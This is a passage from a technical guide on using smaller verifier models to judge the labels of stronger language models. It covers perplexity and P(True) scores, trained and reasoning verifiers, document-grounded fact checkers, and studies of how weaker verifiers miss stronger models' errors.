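| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Using a second model clearly helped on MMLU. The clearest example was OLMo 7B, whose own entropy was no better than chance at detecting its errors (AUROC 0.50), while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers reached 0.90. OLMo was fully confident in mistakes that Qwen didn't make. Cross-model entropy did worse than perplexity, probably mostly because an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the entropy doesn't depend on which letter the labeler chose.

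The results on TriviaQA are less encouraging because the labeler's own entropy or perplexity beat both cross-model scores in 12 of the 29 pairs. TriviaQA answers are free text, and Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity can penalize a phrasing the verifier would not have used. When Llama 3 8B answered and Qwen2.5-7B verified, the average perplexity was 97 even on questions that both models got right. A perplexity of 97 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.01. A few extreme values may have raised the average, but these scores should not be read as probabilities that an answer is correct.

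On GSM8K, it worked far better to have the verifier solve the problem itself and the operator check whether the two answers matched. This takes more compute, but mean AUROC was 0.90. On MMLU the same method got 0.76, hardly better than perplexity's 0.75 on the same pairs. This makes sense because on a multiple-choice question, the probability the verifier gives a letter already reflects its own answer. On a math problem, the verifier reads the labeler's worked solution, and if the second line contains a mistake, the verifier probably still gives the later lines fairly high probability because they follow from it.

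These results provide little direct evidence about weaker verifiers. In every pair, including those in the appendices, the verifier was at least as accurate as the labeler on that benchmark, and Gorbett and Jana list the lack of weaker verifiers as a limitation. The closest evidence comes from the five pairs where the verifier was more accurate by 5 points or less. In all five, the labeler's own entropy had a higher AUROC than cross-model perplexity. The worst result was for Qwen2.5-7B verifying Mistral 7B on TriviaQA with a passage, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, below chance, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy.

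Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and slightly larger gaps could be enough. Llama 3 8B was only about 5.3 points more accurate than OLMo 7B on MMLU, yet its perplexity still reached 0.82. The size of the gap made no clear difference across the MMLU pairs, but on TriviaQA with a passage, perplexity worked better the further ahead the verifier was. This suggests that a weaker verifier may work poorly on open questions.

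### Asking the verifier whether the label is true

Asking the verifier directly was the worst of the four methods in Gorbett and Jana's tests. They asked whether the proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The mean AUROC was 0.52 on MMLU, 0.51 and 0.53 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.60 on GSM8K.

Even these numbers are unstable. Another appendix in the paper reports the same test on GSM8K for eight of the same pairs. Those eight average 0.63 in one appendix and 0.46 in the other, and every pair is lower in the second. Such a large difference between runs of what should be the same test suggests that the result depends on small details of the set-up.

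Guo and colleagues examined lm-polygraph, a widely used library for measuring model uncertainty, with three Qwen3 models judging their own answers. The library reads the probability that the next token is "True". But the prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, and the models' most probable next token was usually an answer to that question instead. On 500 MMLU questions, it was one of the letters A to D in 387 cases for the smallest model and in all 500 for the largest. Often the letter was C or D, which weren't options in the true-or-false question. "True" and "False" together typically had a probability of around one in ten billion or less.

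The library returned a score anyway, and it was no better than chance. Dividing by the sum of "True" and "False" largely repaired it:

| How the score was read | AUROC on MMLU | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" alone | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| "True" divided by "True" plus "False" | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" can give a useful score even when both are this small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "True" has a probability of 2 in ten billion for one label and "False" has 1 in ten billion. For another label, "True" has 3 in ten billion and "False" has 9. The raw probability of "True" ranks the second label higher, but it mostly reflects how much probability went to other tokens. After division, the first label scores 0.67 and the second 0.25, which matches the verifier's preference between the two words.

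Gorbett and Jana describe reading the probability of "Yes" but do not mention dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their near-chance results may therefore be partly due to how the scores were read, and they are not strong evidence that a verifier of that size can't judge. Division does not always make the scores informative, however. In a different task, where Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many readers would answer a question correctly, the scores were at chance even after division. They became informative only when the researchers started the model's reply for it, so that the next token had to be the forecast. Checking which token the verifier is about to write takes a minute and should come before any conclusion about how well it judges.

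### Newer verifiers on tool calls and long tasks

Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 are much weaker than current models. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested the approach in October 2026 with newer open verifiers, mainly Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The labelers were larger models, which the paper does not name, working as agents that act by calling programs. The verifier scored their tool calls, such as a command to refund a specific amount on an order. Programs or reference answers determined which calls were correct.

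The researchers repeated the comparison within a single model, Qwen3-32B. Using the same prompt content, they either had the model write a confidence from 0 to 100 or read its probability of "Yes" against "No". The probability gave an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the written confidence on five of six datasets. Stated confidence therefore still omits information that the model has, three years after GPT-4 was found to repeatedly state 0.9.

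The best score depended on the kind of error. The yes-or-no probability did well at judging whether a whole sequence of actions had succeeded. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the labeler's stated confidence. The label's token probabilities were often better when the likely error was in a particular value, such as an amount or a name. On calls that lacked a required value, the yes-or-no score fell to 0.52, about chance. Overall, the advantage over the labeler's stated confidence was small, about 0.02 in AUROC across five datasets. The paper reports a much larger advantage on hard programming problems (0.83 against 0.60), but that result came from a large open verifier, so it isn't evidence that small verifiers would have the same advantage.

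Token probabilities can also rank labels backwards. Suppose a customer asks for a partial refund of $37.50, and the labeler refunds the full $50. Full refunds are more common, so the verifier may give the wrong call 0.5 and the right one 0.4. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by running the verifier a second time with the customer's request removed:

corrected score = ln p_v(ŷ | everything) − ln p_v(ŷ | everything except the request).

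Suppose that, without the request, the full refund has a probability of 0.6 and the partial refund has a probability of 0.01. Their corrected scores are then ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and ln(0.4/0.01), or 3.7, which puts them back in the right order. This correction, known as pointwise mutual information, doesn't always help. On NESTFUL, a set of nested calls, it lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.55, possibly because common values are common partly because they are often right, and the correction discards that information.

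The 14B verifier's label probabilities were about as good as the 32B model's, with AUROC differing by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. For the yes-or-no score, the larger model was significantly better in six of nine comparisons. Assigning a probability to a label apparently takes less ability than judging whether a label is correct. If that holds more widely, label probabilities would be a better choice than direct questions for an operator with a small verifier. The evidence is limited, though, because Zhao and colleagues tested only two sizes of one model family and nothing with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

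Label probabilities worked poorly on most of the longer tasks tested. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 carry out software, office and other multi-step tasks. One baseline was the length-normalized probability of the agent's final action under Qwen-3.8 27B. Its AUROC was 0.47 on SWE-Bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), 0.61 on the office tasks and 0.46 on the third benchmark. When the same Qwen model read the whole record and stated a confidence, the AUROCs were 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65.

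The failed score still had a low calibration error on SWE-Bench Verified, 0.10, because its values clustered around an average of 0.69 and the agents succeeded 73% of the time. It behaved much like the useless constant verifier that returns the base rate for every label.

Zhao and colleagues scored a single call and gave the verifier the request, so it had most of the evidence needed to judge the call. But the last action of a long task may be only a message that the bug is fixed, which is about equally probable whether or not it is true.

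## Verifiers trained to judge and verifiers that reason first

The scores in the previous section come from models that were not trained to check labels. An operator who has a few hundred or a few thousand labels already marked right or wrong can train a verifier on them. This training can make even a small model a useful checker, particularly if the model writes out its reasoning or can compare the label with a source document.

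### Training on labels already marked right or wrong

To train a verifier for the film reviews, the operator takes reviews whose true labels are known, runs the labeler on them, and marks each of its labels right or wrong. The verifier reads a review and a label and outputs a score s between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the verifier to reduce a loss, commonly

loss = −ln s if the label is right, and −ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

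A wrong label with a score of 0.9 adds a loss of 2.30, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.22. If the verifier can't distinguish between the labels in a group, and 70% of them are right, a score of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. The score therefore estimates the probability that a label is right, as long as new labels resemble the training labels.

The share of right answers in a verifier's training data often differs from the share among the labels it will score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, for example, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). After such training, a score of 0.5 means that the label looks no more like the right solutions than the wrong ones. If the labeler is right 90% of the time, a label with that score is about 90% likely to be right.

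Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this approach with OpenAI's GPT-3 models on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a labeler, which they call the generator, on about 7,500 problems, stopping after two passes through the data because more training made its solutions less varied. The labeler then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all, and they marked a solution as right if it reached the right final answer. This method is easy to apply, but it also marks solutions as right when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right number. They then trained the verifier for a single pass through the marked solutions.

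At test time the labeler wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters each, the labeler and verifier together did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The verifier did not help when the training set was small.

The verifier gave a score after every token of the solution. It learned more slowly than a version that scored only the finished solution, but ended up better. Cobbe and colleagues also found that verifiers did slightly better when they started from a copy of the labeler, perhaps because a copy already models the labeler's way of writing. This is a small reason to use a verifier related to the labeler.

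### Large labelers with small verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the labeler and the verifier separately, and found that a large labeler with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics, which a small model can learn too.

This result is weaker support for small verifiers than it seems, because it doesn't show that they catch errors as well as large ones. The experiment measured the accuracy of the selected solution, and a large labeler writes more correct solutions, so even a random choice among them would be right more often. In *TinyGSM* (2023), which used much smaller models on the same kind of problem, the verifier's size mattered more than the labeler's. Increasing the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters improved performance by 7.2%, while the same increase in the labeler improved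 it by 5.1%.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. With enough attempts, the labeler writes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training a labeler against a verifier carries the same risk.

### Writing out a check before the verdict

Cobbe's verifier scores a solution without writing any reasoning, so it has to find any mistake in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues call this design discriminative, and they trained generative verifiers to compare with it. The simplest generative verifier is trained to answer a question like the one used for P(True), and its score is the probability of "Yes". The better version writes a step-by-step check before it answers.

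In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Tim buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution prices the bundle at $8, as if the two services normally cost $10 together. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution 0.0015. In another example, the solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units. The discriminative verifier gave it 0.84, and the generative verifier gave it 0.25. The researchers picked these examples to show what the method can do, so they aren't typical.

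Once a verifier has written that a step is wrong, it will nearly always answer "No", so a single check gives something close to a yes-or-no score. For a graded score, the verifier writes K different checks of the same label, and the system averages the results:

score = (1/K) × Σ p_v("Yes" | x, ŷ, check i), summed over the K checks.

Suppose four checks of the label "negative" on the misread film review give probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.04. The score is their average, 0.25. The third check was presumably misled by "disappointing", and the other three outweighed it, but averaging wouldn't help if all four had made the same mistake.

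The verifier is also trained on written checks. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them for the grade-school problems. Zhang and colleagues gave it a correct solution alongside each one it checked, to make errors easier to spot. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, and they removed the correct solutions before training because the verifier wouldn't have them when it was used.

Gemini 1.0 Pro was also the labeler, and the verifiers were Gemma models with at most 9 billion parameters, which Zhang and colleagues describe as less capable. Using the 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. When Gemini was prompted to judge the same solutions, with 32 votes on each, it did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, so training mattered more than general ability on this task.

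The written checks helped most on harder material. A verifier that wrote checks, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the college mathematics questions in MMLU to 56.1%, compared with 53.0% for the discriminative verifier and 47.6% with no verifier. On elementary mathematics the two verifiers were almost equal, at 91.1% and 90.6%.

### More answers or more checks

On MATH-500, the generative verifier matched the discriminative one while choosing among 6.4 times fewer solutions, so about 5 per problem instead of 32. But Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 checks per solution, which makes 160 written checks for those five solutions. If a solution costs S and a check costs C, and the discriminative verifier's single pass costs almost nothing, the generative verifier is cheaper only when

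5S + 160C < 32S, or C < 0.17S.

Each check must therefore use less than about a sixth of the compute needed to generate a solution. A verifier that uses far less compute than the labeler can meet this limit. If a check takes as much compute as a solution, the generative system needs about five times as much compute as the discriminative one to reach the same accuracy.

Fewer checks may be enough. On GSM8K, averaging two sampled checks beat using a single check generated without sampling. On college mathematics, one check per solution beat the discriminative verifier.

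The trade-off is different for most labeling because there are few possible answers. Another attempt at a math problem may find the right answer, but 32 attempts at labeling a film review, with three labels to choose from, will mostly repeat the same one or two. Once the operator has a label and only wants to know whether to trust it, extra money is probably better spent on a few more checks.

### Ratings for pairs of answers

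In *Calibrated Reasoning* (September 2025), Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained an "explanatory verifier", a version of Qwen3-8B that reads a question and two proposed answers and reasons about them. It then gives each answer its own rating from 0 to 10, so both can get a low one.

The math training data had 3,634 pairs of Qwen3-8B's own answers to only 628 problems, including 294 pairs set aside for validation. A second stage added programming problems. Garg and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward for each rating was

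ln p̂ if the answer is right, and ln(1 − p̂) if it is wrong, with p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08 × rating.

For a wrong answer, the verifier's reward is −2.30 if it gives a rating of 10, −0.69 for a 5 and −0.11 for a 0. A confident mistake therefore lowers the reward much more than an uncertain rating does.

The formula keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9, which slightly distorts the ratings. If 70% of similar answers are right, the rating with the highest expected reward is 7.5, not 7. Any answer at least 90% likely to be right should get a 10. An operator who wants probabilities should use p̂ instead of dividing the rating by ten.

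Before training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly everything a 10, and about half of the answers were right whatever rating they got. Training spread the ratings across the scale, and the share of right answers then rose with the rating, close to the line for perfect calibration. But early in the second stage of training, the ratings bunched around 5, and Garg and colleagues had to allow longer reasoning and remove the hardest problems, among other changes.

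The trained verifier also became better at recognizing when both answers were wrong, a situation in which majority voting often fails. When Qwen3-8B failed a problem in all 16 attempts, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so a vote would have chosen that answer.

Garg and colleagues also tried the verifier on Qwen3-32B, a labeler four times its size. The system generated two answers, and more only if the verifier rejected both. On the 2025 AIME it reached 77% accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. That is encouraging for small verifiers, but the exam has only 30 problems, and the verifier and labeler belong to the same model family.

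The written explanations helped less reliably. When a model used them to produce a final answer, accuracy rose from 65% to 71% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the 2025 AIME, but fell from 77% to 76% for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 exam.

### Small models that learn when the labeler is wrong

Some verifiers can't do the labeling task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, had the labeler answer each question 30 times and measured how similar the answers were. A small neural network, which never saw the question or the words of the answers, then predicted from the pattern of similarities whether each answer was right.

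The network ranked answers fairly well with little marked data. Its AUROC on answers from Llama 3 8B was 0.77 with 100 marked questions from TriviaQA and 0.82 with 4,000. Calibration needed more data. The expected calibration error fell from 0.095 with 100 questions to 0.020 with 4,000.

Li and colleagues argue against small verifiers that read the text, because a strong labeler should already avoid most of the mistakes that a much weaker language model could detect. Their results only partly support this. They compared their network with APRICOT, which fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model, on the labeler's output and stated confidence. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, APRICOT's AUROC for Llama 3's answers was 0.78 and their network's was 0.77. A small model can apparently learn which answers to distrust even if it can't produce better ones.

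APRICOT did much worse on new data. The table shows AUROC for both methods after training on Llama 3's answers to TriviaQA. Figures in parentheses are for versions trained on that row's labeler and dataset.

| Tested on | Similarity network | APRICOT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B's answers to TriviaQA | 0.81 (0.81) | 0.76 (0.78) |
| Llama 3's answers to CoQA | 0.77 (0.77) | 0.59 (0.78) |
| Vicuna 7B's answers to CoQA | 0.73 (0.75) | 0.59 (0.74) |

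Both methods transferred well to another labeler on the same questions. Only the similarity network transferred well to different questions, probably because APRICOT had learned which TriviaQA topics were hard. Calibration was worse with a new labeler. The network's calibration error on Vicuna's TriviaQA answers was 0.07, compared with 0.02 when it had trained on Vicuna. An operator who changes labelers can probably keep the ranking but should recheck the probabilities.

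Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, found similar transfer with an even simpler model, logistic regression. They paraphrased the prompt, reordered its sentences or made other changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and measured how much the labeler's answers varied. A regression trained on Llama 2 13B's answers ranked GPT-4's answers almost as well as one trained on GPT-4's own, with AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 lower on four question sets. The largest loss for any pair of labelers on those sets was 0.08. An operator could therefore train the verifier with a cheap labeler and then switch to an expensive one.

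The AUROCs may overstate how well the method works. Pedapati and colleagues counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped moderately with the reference answer, so some answers were probably graded incorrectly. The method also did poorly on summaries by BART, an older summarization model, with an AUROC of 0.57.

Methods based on agreement have two larger drawbacks. A labeler that repeats the same wrong answer looks reliable, as Qwen3-8B would have on its hardest problems. The repeated answers also all come from the labeler, which is usually the expensive model. In the earlier price example, labeling 100,000 items once with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $2,800. Labeling them 30 times would cost up to $84,000, far more than having Astra check every label itself.

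Predicting errors from the question alone takes less compute. Li, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmonized Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier to do this and combined its output with an existing uncertainty score. Like surrogate confidence, the classifier can flag hard items but can't catch a mistake on an easy one.

### Checking a label against a document

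If a labeler states that a contract ends in March 2027, a verifier given the contract can check the claim just by finding the date, without any knowledge of the company. Access to evidence can therefore make up for a lack of knowledge, and small models have done well at this kind of check.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of checkers that score whether a document supports a claim. Much of the work went into making difficult training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when taken together. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset.

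The best of these checkers, which had 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of 74.7% on ten datasets of human-labeled claims, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

A verifier with a balanced accuracy of 74.7% still makes many mistakes. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct, and the verifier accepts 74.7% of the correct labels and rejects 74.7% of the incorrect ones. About 96% of the accepted labels are then correct, but the verifier rejects 30% of all labels, and three quarters of those are correct. Adjusting the threshold may not help much, because most verifiers of this kind return scores near 0 or 1.

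*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a successor with 8 billion parameters that reasons and explains its verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training explanations, and filtering reduced the examples from 52,000 to 28,000. Training without the filtering lowered the final score from 86.4 to 81.2. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded explanations that led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the right verdict.

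That final score of 86.4 is an average F1 over twelve datasets, and GPT-5.2 got 86.1. Checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The cost difference is large enough to trust, but the 0.3-point difference in score is too small. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gives results for eleven of the same datasets, and the earlier MiniCheck model averages about 86 there, compared with 81 in Si and colleagues' table. OpenAI's o3-mini averages 87, slightly above FaithLens's average on those datasets. The test items or prompts may have differed between the papers, and such details evidently can change scores by more than 0.3 points.

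Reasoning seems essential for an even smaller checker. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. It reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The same model trained to give only a verdict reached 57.5%.

Both comparisons need caution. Unlike MiniCheck, ThinknCheck was trained on the benchmark's own development set. The version of ThinknCheck without reasoning also looks broken. Its balanced accuracy on a set of scientific claims was 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to give a readable verdict. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck shows that a model of about this size can do well without writing out any reasoning first.

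Prompting the 1-billion-parameter model to reason, without training, lowered its accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. After training, accuracy was highest when rationales were of medium length. The verifier accepted too many claims when its rationales were very short and rejected too many when they were very long. Difficult claims probably cause some of the long rationales, so cutting those rationales short might not help.

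Giving a verifier the evidence doesn't make up for weak arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into documents and claims, so that checking a claim required arithmetic but no information from outside the document. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and the larger MiniCheck 51.3%, both barely better than guessing.

A checker that gives only yes or no can still produce a graded score if an answer contains several claims. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the fraction of checked claims that pass, so an answer with three of four claims supported scores 0.75. On 958 items, this score had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the labelers' stated confidence. The fraction isn't inherently the probability that the answer is correct, though, since one false claim can make an answer wrong.

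### What each design needs

The table compares the designs as their developers used them. The amounts of data are not minimum requirements.

| Design | Training data | Work to score one label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative verifier (Cobbe and colleagues) | 7,500 problems with known answers, 100 solutions each | One pass, nothing written | 0 to 1 |
| Generative verifier (Zhang and colleagues) | Marked solutions with written checks | Up to 32 written checks | 0 to 1, averaged |
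| Explanatory verifier (Garg and colleagues) | 3,634 marked pairs for math, plus programming problems | A second answer and one written check | 0 to 10 |
| Agreement among answers (Pedapati and colleagues) | 250 to 1,000 marked answers | About 25 more answers from the labeler | 0 to 1 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 35,000 general examples, none from the operator | One pass, about $0.02 per 1,000 claims | 0 to 1, mostly near the ends |
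| FaithLens | 28,000 general examples, none from the operator | One written check, about $0.08 per 1,000 claims | Yes or no, with an explanation |

A document checker is the obvious first choice when each label comes with a text that can support or contradict it, because it requires no marked labels. A few hundred marked labels are still useful for measuring how often the checker is wrong on the task. Without such a text, an operator with a few thousand marked labels can train a discriminative verifier and score millions more at very little cost. Written checks make more sense when errors are hidden in multi-step reasoning, as in the streaming problem, than when the label is one word about a short review.

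## How well a weaker verifier catches a stronger model's errors

An operator with no marked labels can't train a verifier, but can still prompt an ordinary model to judge each label. The scores then depend on how well that model notices the labeler's mistakes. The largest study of this question, from 2025, tested 225 pairings of labeler and verifier. Its main result was that the better the labeler was, the fewer of its errors a given verifier caught. Tests from 2026 show that smaller verifiers can still be useful for frontier labelers, but mostly on questions that aren't too hard for the verifier.

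### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers and their own. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from twelve benchmarks: 2,347 math problems from eight of them, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate-level science from the other three. All the questions had known answers, which the verifiers never saw.

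Each model answered each question 64 times. A question's difficulty was measured by the share of correct answers, averaged over all 15 models, so 0.9 is easy and 0.1 is hard. The same answers were used to measure each model's accuracy on the task. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect" rather than a graded score.

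### Better labelers make errors that are harder to catch

On the math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Qwen3-32B is better at math than Qwen2.5-72B despite having less than half as many parameters. On one group of hard problems, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B.

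TPR moved slightly in the other direction. It was above 70% for most pairs and approached 100% for the strongest labelers. A verifier with a TPR near 100% and a TNR of 17% accepts nearly all correct labels, but also 83% of incorrect ones.

Strong labelers mostly fail on hard problems, but this doesn't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues compared TNR only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. The verifiers were therefore judging different wrong answers to the same problems. GPT-4.1 mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in the wrong answers of better labelers.

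Suppose the task is to label whether a contract allows early termination. A weak labeler might write that clause 9 allows it and then answer "no". A verifier can catch this error without understanding the contract, because the answer contradicts the explanation. A strong labeler might reason correctly from clause 9 and answer "yes", but overlook an exception in clause 14. The verifier has to notice the missing exception to catch this error.

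Mistakes in the answer keys may exaggerate the effect. If the key to a problem is wrong, every model appears to fail it, so the problem stays in the comparison. A strong labeler's "wrong" answer may then be right, and a verifier that correctly accepts it gets a lower TNR. The two Qwen models may also share some mistakes. Neither explanation is likely to account for most of the drop, since TNR fell with stronger labelers in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

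The pattern also held with Qwen3-235B as the verifier and with two other prompts, one with an instruction to solve the problem first. It held too for versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, although their TNR seems to have fallen less.

### What this does to the accepted labels

The formula given earlier for the accuracy of accepted labels comes from Bayes' rule. With b for the base rate, correct labels that pass make up b × TPR of all labels, and wrong labels that slip through make up (1 − b) × (1 − TNR). Dividing b × TPR by the sum of the two gives the accuracy. The same reasoning gives the share of rejected labels that really are wrong:

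P(wrong | rejected) = (1 − b) × TNR / ((1 − b) × TNR + b × (1 − TPR)).

Take 1,000 labels, 90% of them correct, and assume a TPR of 95%. The table compares the two values of TNR.

| | TNR 68% | TNR 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 32 | 83 |
| Correct labels rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 68 | 17 |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 96.4% | 91.2% |
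| Share of rejected labels that are wrong | 60% | 27% |

At a TNR of 17%, the verifier gain is only 1.2 percentage points, and 83 of the 100 errors enter the dataset. The rejections are still somewhat useful for human review, because the 62 rejected labels contain 17 errors, while 62 labels picked at random would contain about six.

Writing the rule in odds shows when a verifier helps at all:

odds of being correct after acceptance = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR).

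Before checking, the odds that a label is correct are 9 to 1. Acceptance by a verifier with a TNR of 68% multiplies those odds by 2.97, while a TNR of 17% gives a multiplier of 1.14. If TPR equals 1 − TNR, acceptance doesn't change the odds, and if TPR is lower than that, accepted labels are less likely to be correct than unchecked ones. This holds at any base rate.

The example uses the same base rate for both cases, but a labeler whose errors are easy to catch is usually a worse labeler. If such a labeler is right 60% of the time and the verifier has a TNR of 68%, about 82% of the accepted labels are correct. Verification adds 22 points, but the result is still well below the 91.2% from the stronger labeler with the poor verifier, so a large gain from verification is not a reason to choose a weak labeler.

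Checking sometimes nearly closes the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

### Verifiers that compare labels with their own answers

Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that verifiers accepted, which rose as problems became easier. The true negative rate (TNR), the share of errors they caught, showed no consistent trend, except that long-reasoning verifiers also caught more errors on easier problems.

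Verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and treat their own result as the standard. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer. In a large sample of GPT-4o's judgments, it had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. These mistakes explain the loss of correct labels, but the drop from 68% to 17% is due to the scarcity of surface errors.

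A verifier that accepts only labels matching its own answer can do worse than guessing when there are few possible labels. Suppose there are three, and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct label. When the labeler is also wrong, the two agree half the time, so TNR is 50% and balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, TNR would be 89% and balanced accuracy 44%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason balanced accuracy fell below 50% on the hardest logic and reading problems. Most labeling tasks have few categories, so a verifier may do harm when the items are too hard for it.

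In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge can't answer the question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human annotators marked the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers.

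The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human verdicts beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Same, with expert reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Same, with expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
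| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge was close to chance on questions it had got wrong. With an expert's answer as a reference, even Qwen2.5 7B judged better than GPT-4o did without one. Kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct, which may be why GPT-4o's highest kappa is for questions it couldn't answer.

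The reference has to be correct. When all five judges were given GPT-4o's own answers to questions it had answered correctly, they did nearly as well as with the experts' answers (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). References that people had altered to contain a mistake lowered kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference and the 0.50 with the answer to an unrelated question. Using a judge's own unchecked answer as the reference is therefore risky. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers. On questions it couldn't answer itself, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, although the margins of error overlap.

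A correct reference is a good way to compare several models on the same questions, but it doesn't help with labeling new items, because an operator who has the reference answer already has the label. The experts also needed about an hour to write and check each question and answer. A strong model can write references faster, but 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the existing benchmark had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Source documents, where they exist, are a more realistic aid.

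### When weak and strong verifiers perform alike

Zhou and colleagues found that, across all the problems they used, models that solved more were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship changed when they divided the problems by difficulty.

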